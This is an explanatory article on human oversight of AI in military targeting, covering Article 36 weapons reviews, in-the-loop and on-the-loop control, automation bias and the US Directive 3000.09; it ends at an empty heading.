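# Human oversight and review of AI in weapons and other sensitive systems

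## What human oversight is meant to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is everything people do to check and correct an AI system, from approving its purchase to stopping it in use. Human review is the part in which a person examines a system, or one of its outputs, before anyone acts on it. Armed forces use AI to guide drones, search surveillance footage and draw up lists of targets, and police forces use it to match faces. An error in any of these jobs can kill someone or put an innocent person under suspicion. Governments and companies mostly respond to this risk by saying that a person will check the system or its output.

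*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. In the paper's account, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. By that definition, an officer who approves every item on a list, and would have approved any other list just as readily, is not exercising oversight.

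### One attack, from purchase to inquiry

Suppose an army buys software that uses drone video, phone locations and old intelligence reports to mark buildings likely to hold weapons. A year later, during a war, the software marks a warehouse at the edge of a town, and an aircraft bombs it. The steps in this example are ordinary, and a person could have caught a mistake at six of them.

The earliest check is legal review. Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Engineers then test the software on footage whose contents they already know. They measure how often it makes mistakes, such as taking a grain store for an arms depot, and whether it does worse at dusk. They can take their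 time because no lives depend on the results yet. But the software may do better on test-range footage than in combat, where an enemy will try to fool it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, warns in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that opponents may tamper with data or exploit a system's weaknesses.

The third point is mission planning, when the commander and staff decide which districts the software will cover, what kinds of building it may mark, how old the intelligence can be, and which strikes must go to a more senior officer. These decisions shape everything after them. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers in Denmark compiled with 49 practitioners and experts, divides the life of a military AI system into nine stages, from before development to review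 and retirement. Its first piece of advice is to set limits early, so that people involved later have meaningful choices to make.

This is the first stage that concerns the warehouse itself. A targeting officer opens its entry, looks at a photograph, a confidence score and perhaps the summary of a phone call, and then approves the strike, refuses it or asks for more information. Once the aircraft is on its way, the crew and the operators supervise. If a bus full of children pulls into the yard, they have to call off the attack, which is possible only if someone is watching and the weapon can still be stopped. Crews can steer some missiles away in their last seconds, but they cannot recall a shell after firing it.

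The last point is the inquiry, in which investigators compare what the software marked with what the warehouse held, and ask who approved the strike and on what evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urges states to develop common good practice for this stage, which it calls auditing, reporting and post-action review, as well as for testing and legal review. An inquiry comes too late for the people in the warehouse, but it is the army's best chance to find out whether the five earlier checks had any effect.

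Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people watch many outputs over weeks and retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts. If targeting software confuses grain stores with arms depots one time in ten, an officer looking at one warehouse has little chance of noticing, however diligent. Someone who reviewed three months of strikes would probably see the pattern, but an army that assigns all its reviewers to approving individual strikes has nobody in a position to do so.

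### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases dominate public discussion of human oversight. A person is *in the loop* when the system needs their approval for each action, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, because of doubt, distraction or a lost radio link, an on-the-loop system will still attack and an in-the-loop system will not.

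The same machine can operate with a person in the loop or on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. Inspecting the hardware may therefore not show which arrangement an army is using, and a change of orders or software could turn one into the other.

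Debates about human oversight of weapons use two phrases, neither of which is a legal standard. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, does not require a person to approve each attack. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", under which people must understand a weapon's use of force and be able to limit it.

The phrases are also applied to two different kinds of machine, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system, such as the warehouse software, gives people information or recommendations and does not itself attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*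 (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) places both in a targeting cycle of four phases: setting objectives, developing targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can be used in several. When an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the error can lead directly to a death, whereas an error in a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

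An officer who reviews buildings flagged by software may have little left to decide. The software has already chosen which hundred buildings, out of perhaps ten thousand, anyone will look at, and which photograph and phone call go with each. The officer sees a score and may have no way to learn what produced it. Time is also short, since an officer who must clear a hundred entries in an eight-hour shift has four minutes and 48 seconds for each, with no breaks. If ten of the hundred are wrong and the officer approves every entry, the review has removed no errors, even though a human approved each one.

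In its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares warns the UN Secretary-General about "rubber-stamping", in which oversight becomes superficial. Blanchard and Bruun write of the human as a "passive approver". In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) mainly blame institutions. They argue that existing arrangements nominally satisfy the requirement for a human in the loop, while incentives, political pressure, opaque systems and over-reliance on machines undermine it. Incentives might do this if, for example, an officer has to explain refusing a target but not approving one.

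A quick approval may still be a good one, because analysts may have spent days on the warehouse before the entry reached the officer, and the software may be very good. In the ICRC submission to the United Nations on military AI, the Red Cross accepts that commanders may use such tools, and that well-designed ones may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm. But if the software is so good that the officer never needs to refuse, the engineers who built and tested it are protecting the town, and the officer's approval adds little.

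Oversight is better judged by what the person was able to do than by speed. According to The AutoPractices Project, people exercise agency over a system if they can understand and reasonably foresee its functions and effects, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. The officer with a score and under five minutes fails the first condition and probably the second. The officer can still refuse, which makes them look responsible for a decision that other people and a machine had largely made. Gaube and colleagues regard this illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it, as the worst outcome of poor design.

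### The legal duties that review serves

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to the warehouse only during an armed conflict, while human rights law applies in both peace and war.

The first imposes three duties on anyone who plans or decides on an attack, and *Additional Protocol I* contains the standard wording.

*Distinction* (articles 48, 51 and 52) means directing attacks only at military objectives and never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The officer must judge, for instance, whether the men loading a lorry outside the warehouse are fighters or hired porters. If in doubt, the officer must presume that a person is a civilian.

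*Proportionality* (articles 51 and 57) forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. For example, someone must judge whether destroying forty rockets justifies the likely death of the family next door. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two. Software can estimate how many people will be at home, but no such estimate can settle whether the harm would be excessive.

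*Precaution* (article 57) means taking constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. A planner might have to decide whether to wait until night, when the street is empty, or to use a smaller bomb. The duty continues after approval. If it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

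The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The core of the three duties still binds them as customary law, which comes from the settled practice of states.

The ICRC told the United Nations that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law, and that they remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. This gives two separate reasons for wanting a person in the process. The person may catch errors, and somebody can answer for the result. An officer who approves attacks without checking them might provide that accountability without catching any errors, and a government that mainly wants someone to blame could settle for that.

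The main human rights treaty is the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). Article 6 prohibits arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. Article 17 protects privacy, family and correspondence against arbitrary or unlawful interference. This protection covers much of the phone and video data that targeting software uses. Article 2(3) entitles anyone whose rights a state has violated to an effective remedy, even when the violator acted in an official capacity.

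The standard for judging whether a killing is arbitrary differs between policing and war. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) sets out a strict test for police, whose force must be necessary and proportionate and may be lethal only as a last resort to protect life. Soldiers in a war have more latitude. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, holds in its General Comment No. 36 that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law is generally not arbitrary. Using the same software with the same officer at the screen might therefore be lawful against an enemy depot but unlawful in a police raid.

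The United Nations committee also extends the right to life to people abroad whom a state's military activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The United States and Israel have long disputed that the Covenant applies that broadly. The committee interprets it to mean that states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and how they identify targets, and must investigate suspected violations. Anyone investigating the warehouse strike would need a record of what the officer saw, so the army has to decide well in advance to keep one.

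Some of these rights offer less protection in an emergency. Under article 4 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a state may suspend some obligations, including privacy, during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend the right to life, and the committee insists that the duties to investigate and remedy unlawful killings also continue to apply. A reviewer of wartime surveillance may therefore have less law to rely on than a reviewer of strikes, even when the surveillance supplies the targets.

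### Too much trust and too little

Even a reviewer with time, evidence and authority can trust a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. An officer with this bias might approve the warehouse as a target because its score is high, barely looking at the photograph, which shows a school bus in the yard. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. An officer tired of last week's false alarms might dismiss a correct warning that the building next door is a clinic.

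Aversion is easy to overlook because refusing a machine's advice feels cautious. Refusing is cautious when the advice is to attack, but ignoring advice to hold back can kill people. Ordering officers to trust the software less is therefore a poor remedy, since it may help an officer who trusts it too much but make one who already distrusts it worse. Gaube and colleagues call the goal "appropriate reliance", meaning that people intervene on the wrong outputs and trust the system where it works well. To do that, officers need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones that does not come from the software.

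### Six questions for any review

The value of a human check depends on a few simple facts, whether the check is a lawyer's opinion on a new missile or a police officer's second look at a facial recognition match.

1. Who reviews? An engineer and a lawyer notice different faults, and a junior officer may find a refusal harder to sustain than a general would.
2. When? A check before purchase can change the system, while one during the attack can only stop it.
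3. Seeing what? The reviewer may have the original video and reports, or just the software's summary of them.
4. In how much time? The number of cases waiting matters as much as the minutes for each.
5. With what power? Some reviewers can refuse or stop an action, others can only advise, and a refusal may carry a cost.
6. Who checks the reviewer? Someone has to compare the approvals with what happened afterwards, preferably someone who did not give them.

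## Legal review of a weapon before it is used

Legal review is potentially the strongest check on a weapon, because a lawyer who objects before purchase can keep the weapon out of the arsenal. The duty to review, set out in article 36 of *Additional Protocol I*, applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The state may not use the weapon if doing so would break international law in all circumstances, and has to restrict its use if it would break the law only in some.

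While governments were drafting the protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international body to judge new weapons. The idea won little support, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Each state therefore reviews its own weapons, usually through a reviewer who works for the ministry that wants them.

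### Who must review, and who does

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but *Keeping up with conflict* (The Strategist, 2019) reported that fewer than 20 states were known to conduct reviews. Some others may review in secret, but there is little sign of it. Experts from eight states met in Sydney in April 2024 to compare methods. In their report, excerpted in *Weapons* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), they still called the practice "far from universal".

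The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted. It does so as a matter of policy and denies that article 36 is customary law. Israel, which is also not a party, takes a similar position. In *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*, Buchan (2026) reports knowing of no other state outside the protocol that reviews its weapons.

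These states still have good reasons to review weapons. No state may use an unlawful weapon, and a state can hardly follow that rule without checking what it buys. An early review can also prevent years of spending on a weapon that the army could never lawfully use. Buchan argues that states also have a legal duty to review weapons under common article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges them to respect humanitarian law and ensure that others respect it. This duty is narrower than the one in article 36. It requires a check against humanitarian law before a weapon reaches the troops, whereas article 36 applies from the first study and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

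### The steps of a review

Article 36 prescribes no review procedure. The standard handbook is still the Red Cross's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006). At the time, committees reviewed weapons in Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, while in Australia and the United States the reviewer was a senior military lawyer who consulted doctors and engineers.

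The reviewer begins with a description of the weapon's design, its intended targets, how it does damage and how the army expects to use it. The review considers only normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or the selling government.

Reviewers then check whether a specific ban covers the weapon. Customary international law forbids poison, chemical and biological weapons, bullets that expand in the body, and lasers designed to blind. Other bans, such as the one on anti-personnel mines, bind only the states that have joined the relevant treaty.

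A weapon that no specific ban covers must still satisfy the general rules. It must not cause unnecessary suffering or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Soldiers must be able to aim it at a particular military objective and limit its effects. Lawand and colleagues would add a test under the Martens clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Buchan thinks the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. The disagreement matters for autonomous weapons because a legal review has few other grounds for considering the belief that a machine should never choose whom to kill.

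The reviewer then checks the written description against evidence, including failure rates, accuracy, the area a warhead covers and medical data on wounds. Lawand and colleagues want reviewers to have the power to order more tests. The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, demand design changes, or attach conditions that the army writes into its rules of engagement. The decision goes into an archive, which is most useful when a modified version of the weapon comes up for review.

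American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They then consider restrictions on its use. A separate Pentagon directive also requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons.

Traditionally, reviewers ask only whether soldiers *can* use a weapon lawfully, and leave commanders to apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution in each attack. That division works for a rifle, but an autonomous weapon's software takes over part of the commander's job. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, therefore proposes adding a "functional review". The reviewer identifies each targeting task that the software performs, finds the legal rule governing it, and examines test data for the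 places where the army intends to use the weapon. Vestner and Rossi likewise conclude in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that reviews of AI used in targeting must cover targeting law.

### A worked example

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. A hypothetical one might recognise tanks by comparing its camera image with patterns learned from thousands of photographs, and attack them without further approval. It would probably pass the older tests easily, because its explosive is ordinary, the wounds it causes are familiar to surgeons, and it can hit a single vehicle.

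A reviewer can learn little from the error rate of a weapon's recognition software without knowing where the army will use the weapon. Suppose that in trials the software recognises 95 of every 100 tanks and mistakes two of every 100 civilian lorries for tanks. On a test range with 100 of each, munitions that attacked everything classed as a tank would make 97 attacks, two of them on lorries. On a road with ten tanks and 500 lorries, they would hit nine or ten tanks and about ten lorries, so roughly half the attacks would be on civilians. The software's error rate is the same in both places, but the road has far more lorries for each tank.

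Weather and terrain matter too. Buchan imagines an armed driverless vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, and much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they deployed it only in suitable conditions. For the loitering munition, such a checklist might read:

- Launch only over areas where recent reconnaissance has found no civilian traffic.
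- Use it only in daylight, and in weather like that of the trials.
- Set it to attack tracked armoured vehicles, never lorries or buses.
- Limit each search to ten square kilometres and 20 minutes, so that the reconnaissance is still current when the munition strikes.
- Keep an operator watching the video with the power to abort. If the radio link fails, the munition must come down unarmed.
- Treat the approval as covering only the software version that the engineers tested.

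Some of this resembles existing practice. The ICRC (2026) reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns that these limits are loosening.

A written condition works only if people follow it. A commander who is under attack and short of artillery may ignore it and launch the munition over a busy road. The reviewer can reduce that risk by requiring engineers to build in some of the limits, such as a map boundary beyond which the warhead will not arm. Proportionality is harder to build in, because the software may correctly recognise a tank but have no information about the clinic beside it. The reviewer must either confine the weapon to places where nothing else is at risk or leave the judgment about proportionality to a person.

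### When the software changes

Good trial results are weaker evidence for AI than for an artillery shell. Engineers often cannot explain why a neural network produces a given output, so a good record may, in Buchan's words, be "more luck than judgement". The training images may come from the wrong season or country. Some systems keep learning after delivery. An enemy can also disguise objects, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software misidentifies it as a military transport. Goussac and Liivoja add that the manufacturer may hold most of the performance data, and that contracts or trade secrets can keep it from the reviewer.

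Software updates are even harder to review. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the weapons stop recognising the tanks, and the army needs new software, perhaps within hours. Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, its legal opinion becomes invalid and a central office must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call that office "a single point of failure" that cannot keep up with the front.

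The tyre update might not count as a substantial change, because the weapon's purpose is still to destroy tanks. But the engineers have trained it to accept a lumpier shape as a tank, and without testing, nobody will know whether it now also accepts a farm trailer stacked with tyres.

The proposed triggers for a new review do not deal well with this. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano borrow a distinction from the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law on cyber operations: "significant changes" require a new review and "minor changes" do not. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw. Buchan asks whether a change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel is not material, but turning a defensive cyber tool into one that pursues attackers into their own networks is. These examples are easy because the engineers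 know what they have changed, whereas retraining an image recogniser can alter its behaviour in ways that nobody intended.

It would be safer to use measured errors to decide when a weapon needs a new review. The army could run every new version on the same test footage, which would include many civilian vehicles, and send the weapon back to the lawyers whenever errors exceeded the level in the original approval. Lawand and colleagues already recommend a new review when new evidence about performance emerges, and this test would produce that evidence before an attack.

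### Whether the proposed answers suffice

Copeland wants review to continue throughout a weapon's life. Lawyers would advise the designers at the start, decide whether the weapon is legal before it is used in war, and monitor it in service. Australia has revised its guide along these lines, and in March 2024 Copeland expected a trial of the functional step to last one to two years. Buchan rejects continuous review and would reopen a case only after a material change to the weapon or a change in the state's legal obligations. If the loitering munition began striking tractors at harvest time, Buchan's approach might never prompt a new review, because nobody had altered the weapon. Australian monitoring could catch the problem, but only if the army kept the video, because the munition destroys its own camera when it hits.

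Lawyers could also take part in testing, as Copeland proposes, by assessing the software in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactics. In July 2026 UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, launched a set of scenarios for the use of autonomous weapons. According to TRANSCEND's *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the set lets states compare how they apply the law without disclosing secrets. Shared scenarios should help lawyers ask the same questions. But they cannot supply pictures of a disguise that the enemy has not yet invented, and Vestner and Borgesano concede that simulations do not easily reproduce reality.

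To speed up reviews, McKee and Colclough suggest letting unit lawyers conduct preliminary reviews and letting regional commands review modifications to weapons that headquarters has already approved. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field, even with legal advisers, have the technical knowledge to review complex AI or can reach the engineers who do. Both concerns seem right, since headquarters is too slow and a brigade lawyer cannot judge a neural network. As a compromise, headquarters could set the test footage and error limits in advance, and the brigade lawyer would confirm that the new version passed. That would handle routine updates, but probably not updates that respond to new enemy tactics.

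None of this makes the reviewer independent. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, points to the benefits of independent bodies to enforce compliance, publication of some results and clear political responsibility for the outcome. States have moved only partly in this direction. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva in March 2025 where officials described their national practices to one another. But the protocol does not oblige a state to publish its findings, and many reviews are secret, so outsiders can seldom find out whether a reviewer has ever rejected a weapon.

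### Software that fires nothing

Lawyers disagree about whether article 36 covers the warehouse software, which does not itself release bombs. Buchan argues that the article covers such software as a "means of warfare", a term he takes to include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. In a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, which Buchan quotes, Boulanin and Verbruggen say that a surveillance system should be reviewed if it collects and processes information used in targeting. That test would require a review of the warehouse software but not of a navigation program. Buchan applies the same reasoning to the systems that Israel has used to propose targets in Gaza, even though people make the final decisions.

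American practice is narrower. The United States reviews "weapons or weapons systems", and an Army regulation limits a system to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. A program that produces a list of buildings has no such effect. Australia's definition, as Lawand and colleagues recorded it, included "targeting devices", so the same program might need a weapons review there but not in the United States. American purchasing rules separately require information systems to comply with the law of armed conflict. Article 36 may still require a review of such software even though it is not an autonomous weapon, because the article covers far more than autonomous weapons.

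The broad reading is better for software that proposes targets or estimates civilian harm, because a flaw in it can recur in hundreds of attacks. The practical argument for the narrow reading is that armies also use software for weather, fuel and translation, and much of its output ends up in target files. Reviewing all of it would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work. But Goussac and Liivoja, who warn against an "overly narrow or legalistic approach", offer a way to decide what needs review, which is to ask whether international law regulates what a system does. The duty of distinction, for example, clearly regulates choosing buildings to bomb but has little to do with forecasting rain.

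Such a review could also help the officer. For software that tracks suspects to their homes, Buchan would have the reviewer warn commanders about excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate before each attack, and make them consider waiting or using a smaller bomb. A reviewer of the warehouse software could require it to display the original video and the age of each report, and set a minimum time for examining each building.

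## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

In the United States, a weapon that can choose its own targets faces another check besides legal review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for designing, testing and using weapons with autonomous functions. Some of these weapons also need approval from three of the department's most senior officials. The directive binds the department's staff and the armed forces, but it is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

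The Department of Defense issued the first version in November 2012. A 2017 amendment to that version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), only updated titles and references, so the January 2023 reissue was the first substantial revision. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), and gained a set of ethical principles for AI and a flowchart for officials. The 2023 version was still the Pentagon's policy in the summer of 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described an attempt to turn parts of it into law.

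### The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, identify and track them, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the warhead, as long as an operator selects the target. The operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. An officer who fires at six tanks on a known hillside is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who launches a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model is using an autonomous one.

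The directive classes weapons with a person on the loop as a subcategory of autonomous weapons, called "operator-supervised". These weapons must let the operator stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, even if they malfunction.

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, and jamming as well as explosives. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions, weapons that an operator guides by hand, unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters in 2023 that several other policies already governed cyber weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department saw no need to add cyber weapons to the directive.

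The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons. It would probably not cover the warehouse software running on an office computer, but it would cover the same software built into an armed drone, as part of the weapon. The Pentagon's best-known rule on human judgment therefore leaves out much of the software that proposes targets.

### What every covered weapon needs

The directive's central rule requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". Because the rule concerns what the design allows, a weapon can satisfy it even if nobody approves its actions after launch. A commander may exercise that judgment beforehand by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long, and against which targets.

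Some of the directive's supporting rules are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have completed the right training. Whoever authorises or directs an attack must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision.

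The testing requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route the service has taken. Engineers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that the software can quickly learn from new data. An army would need this if, for example, its munitions stopped recognising tanks covered in tyres. After later changes, engineers must check that the critical safety features still work.

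The directive sets no numerical limits for any of this. The tests are meant to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since that could be achieved by a weapon that never fired. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The munition that mistakes two lorries in every hundred for tanks might pass or fail, depending on what the officials will accept.

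### Two approvals by senior officials

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval twice, before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

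At the development stage, the officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and limits the chance and consequences of failure. They also check that plans exist for testing and for following the AI principles, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before a weapon is approved for fielding, tests must assess it under realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. The controls, training and tactics must be shown to let people exercise judgment and obey the law. A system must be in place to detect changes in the surroundings, the data or the way troops use the weapon, and lawyers must have finished their full review. The same checks apply to a prototype used in operations, because the directive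 counts that use as fielding.

This process is more demanding than most weapons reviews. It happens early enough to change the design, and the reviewers outrank the people who run the programme and can refuse approval. But everyone involved works for the government. The directive limits the Pentagon-wide working group that supports the reviewers to federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. It does not require the department to publish approvals or refusals.

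An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, change so much that the old approval no longer fits. Someone still has to decide whether a change is that substantial. Including countermeasures is useful because it covers the tyres on the tanks, which a rule based only on the weapon's purpose might miss.

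Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft by attacking materiel.
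- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The exemption for defending uncrewed craft is looser than the one for bases and crewed ships because it does not require the attack to be fast or massed. An escort that destroyed an enemy radar before the radar could guide a missile towards a drone might arguably qualify, though it would look much like an offensive weapon.

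The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the officials who conduct them asks. The rule on human judgment, the testing requirements and the separate requirement for a legal review still apply. But the paragraph on waivers sets no time limit and does not require the department to disclose a waiver to anyone outside it. Weapons are also most likely to reach troops with little testing when the need is urgent, so the waiver removes the senior reviews when there are likely to be the most problems for them to find.

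### A missile, a ship's gun and a hunting drone

Under the directive, a guided missile that a pilot fires at an enemy vehicle picked out on a screen is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself after launch, because the pilot selected the target. It therefore needs no senior review. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous if its seeker finds the vehicle only after launch, provided that the crew follow tactics that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. Those tactics protect any civilian lorries on the same road more than the missile's design does.

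The idea that a person decides is harder to apply to a warship's defensive gun. In automatic mode, its radar picks out incoming missiles and the gun fires at them without waiting for a person to approve. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, and several may arrive together. The gun is an autonomous weapon under the directive because it selects and attacks targets by itself. But it needs no senior review, because an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against fast missile attacks.

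The ship's captain exercises judgment mainly by deciding when to turn the automatic mode on. That may be a simple decision in the middle of the Pacific during a missile attack, but not near a busy airport. The exemption limits targets to materiel but does not expressly exclude vehicles with people inside. Patriot air defence batteries, which have similarly little time to respond, shot down American and British aircraft in 2003. If the navy wanted the gun to fire automatically at swimmers or boarding parties, the exemption would no longer apply, and the three officials would have to approve that use.

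A loitering munition that searches for tanks and dives on any it recognises would need both reviews. The operator knows that there are tanks in the area but has not selected any of them. No exemption fits because the munition is autonomous, attacks instead of defending, and uses lethal force. The officials could refuse it, or approve it under the limits on area, flight time and civilian traffic that a legal reviewer might set. If they approved it, the commander would choose the area and order the launch, and the software would choose the tank. The army would be following the directive even though no person had approved the attack on that particular tank.

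If the manufacturer changed the munition so that it always sent a picture to the operator and waited for a decision, it would become semi-autonomous and would no longer need the senior reviews. A version that kept both modes would still need them, even though the two versions could differ by only a few lines of software.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Its flowchart ends in "Do not develop or field the system" only when the reviewers withhold approval. It also does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people wrongly believe that American policy requires human approval for every use of lethal force.

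### The argument over a flexible standard

The American government has defended the vagueness of "appropriate" as deliberate. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, it argued that the right level of human judgment varies with the type of weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. When Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the 2023 version, she presented it as a way to remain the global leader in safety as well as in developing new systems, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

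The ship's gun is the best example in favour of this position. A rule that a sailor must approve each shot would either get the crew killed or lead the sailor to approve every shot automatically, in which case the approval would only identify someone for a later inquiry. For a missile launched at a single vehicle on an empty plain, a second approval in flight may be less useful than a careful check before launch.

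Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive shows a serious effort to establish policies and processes, but calls it "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. It points out that the 2023 text revises the 2012 policy without radically changing it. Experts interviewed for the Breaking Defense article that called the new version a "green light" likewise found that it contains a clearer approval process but no prohibition.

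Human Rights Watch also cites a 2019 congressional report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the seven years since the Pentagon created it. The reason is unclear. The services may have built nothing that needed review, or the prospect of facing three senior officials may have deterred them. The exemptions and the semi-autonomous category may have covered everything they wanted to build, or the reviews may have been secret. In any case, outsiders had no decided cases to show them what "appropriate" meant in practice.

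That is the weakest point in the American defence. A flexible legal standard can work well when courts or regulators apply it in public and give reasons, because people learn over some years roughly where the limits are. Here the same department writes the standard, applies it and keeps the results to itself. The argument from the ship's gun shows that one rule for all weapons would be a mistake, but a government could still require approval of each attack by weapons that target people and exempt those that shoot down missiles. The directive already separates weapons that attack only materiel from the rest when it decides which ones need senior review, but it does not use that distinction to set a minimum for human judgment.

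### What counts as autonomous in 2026

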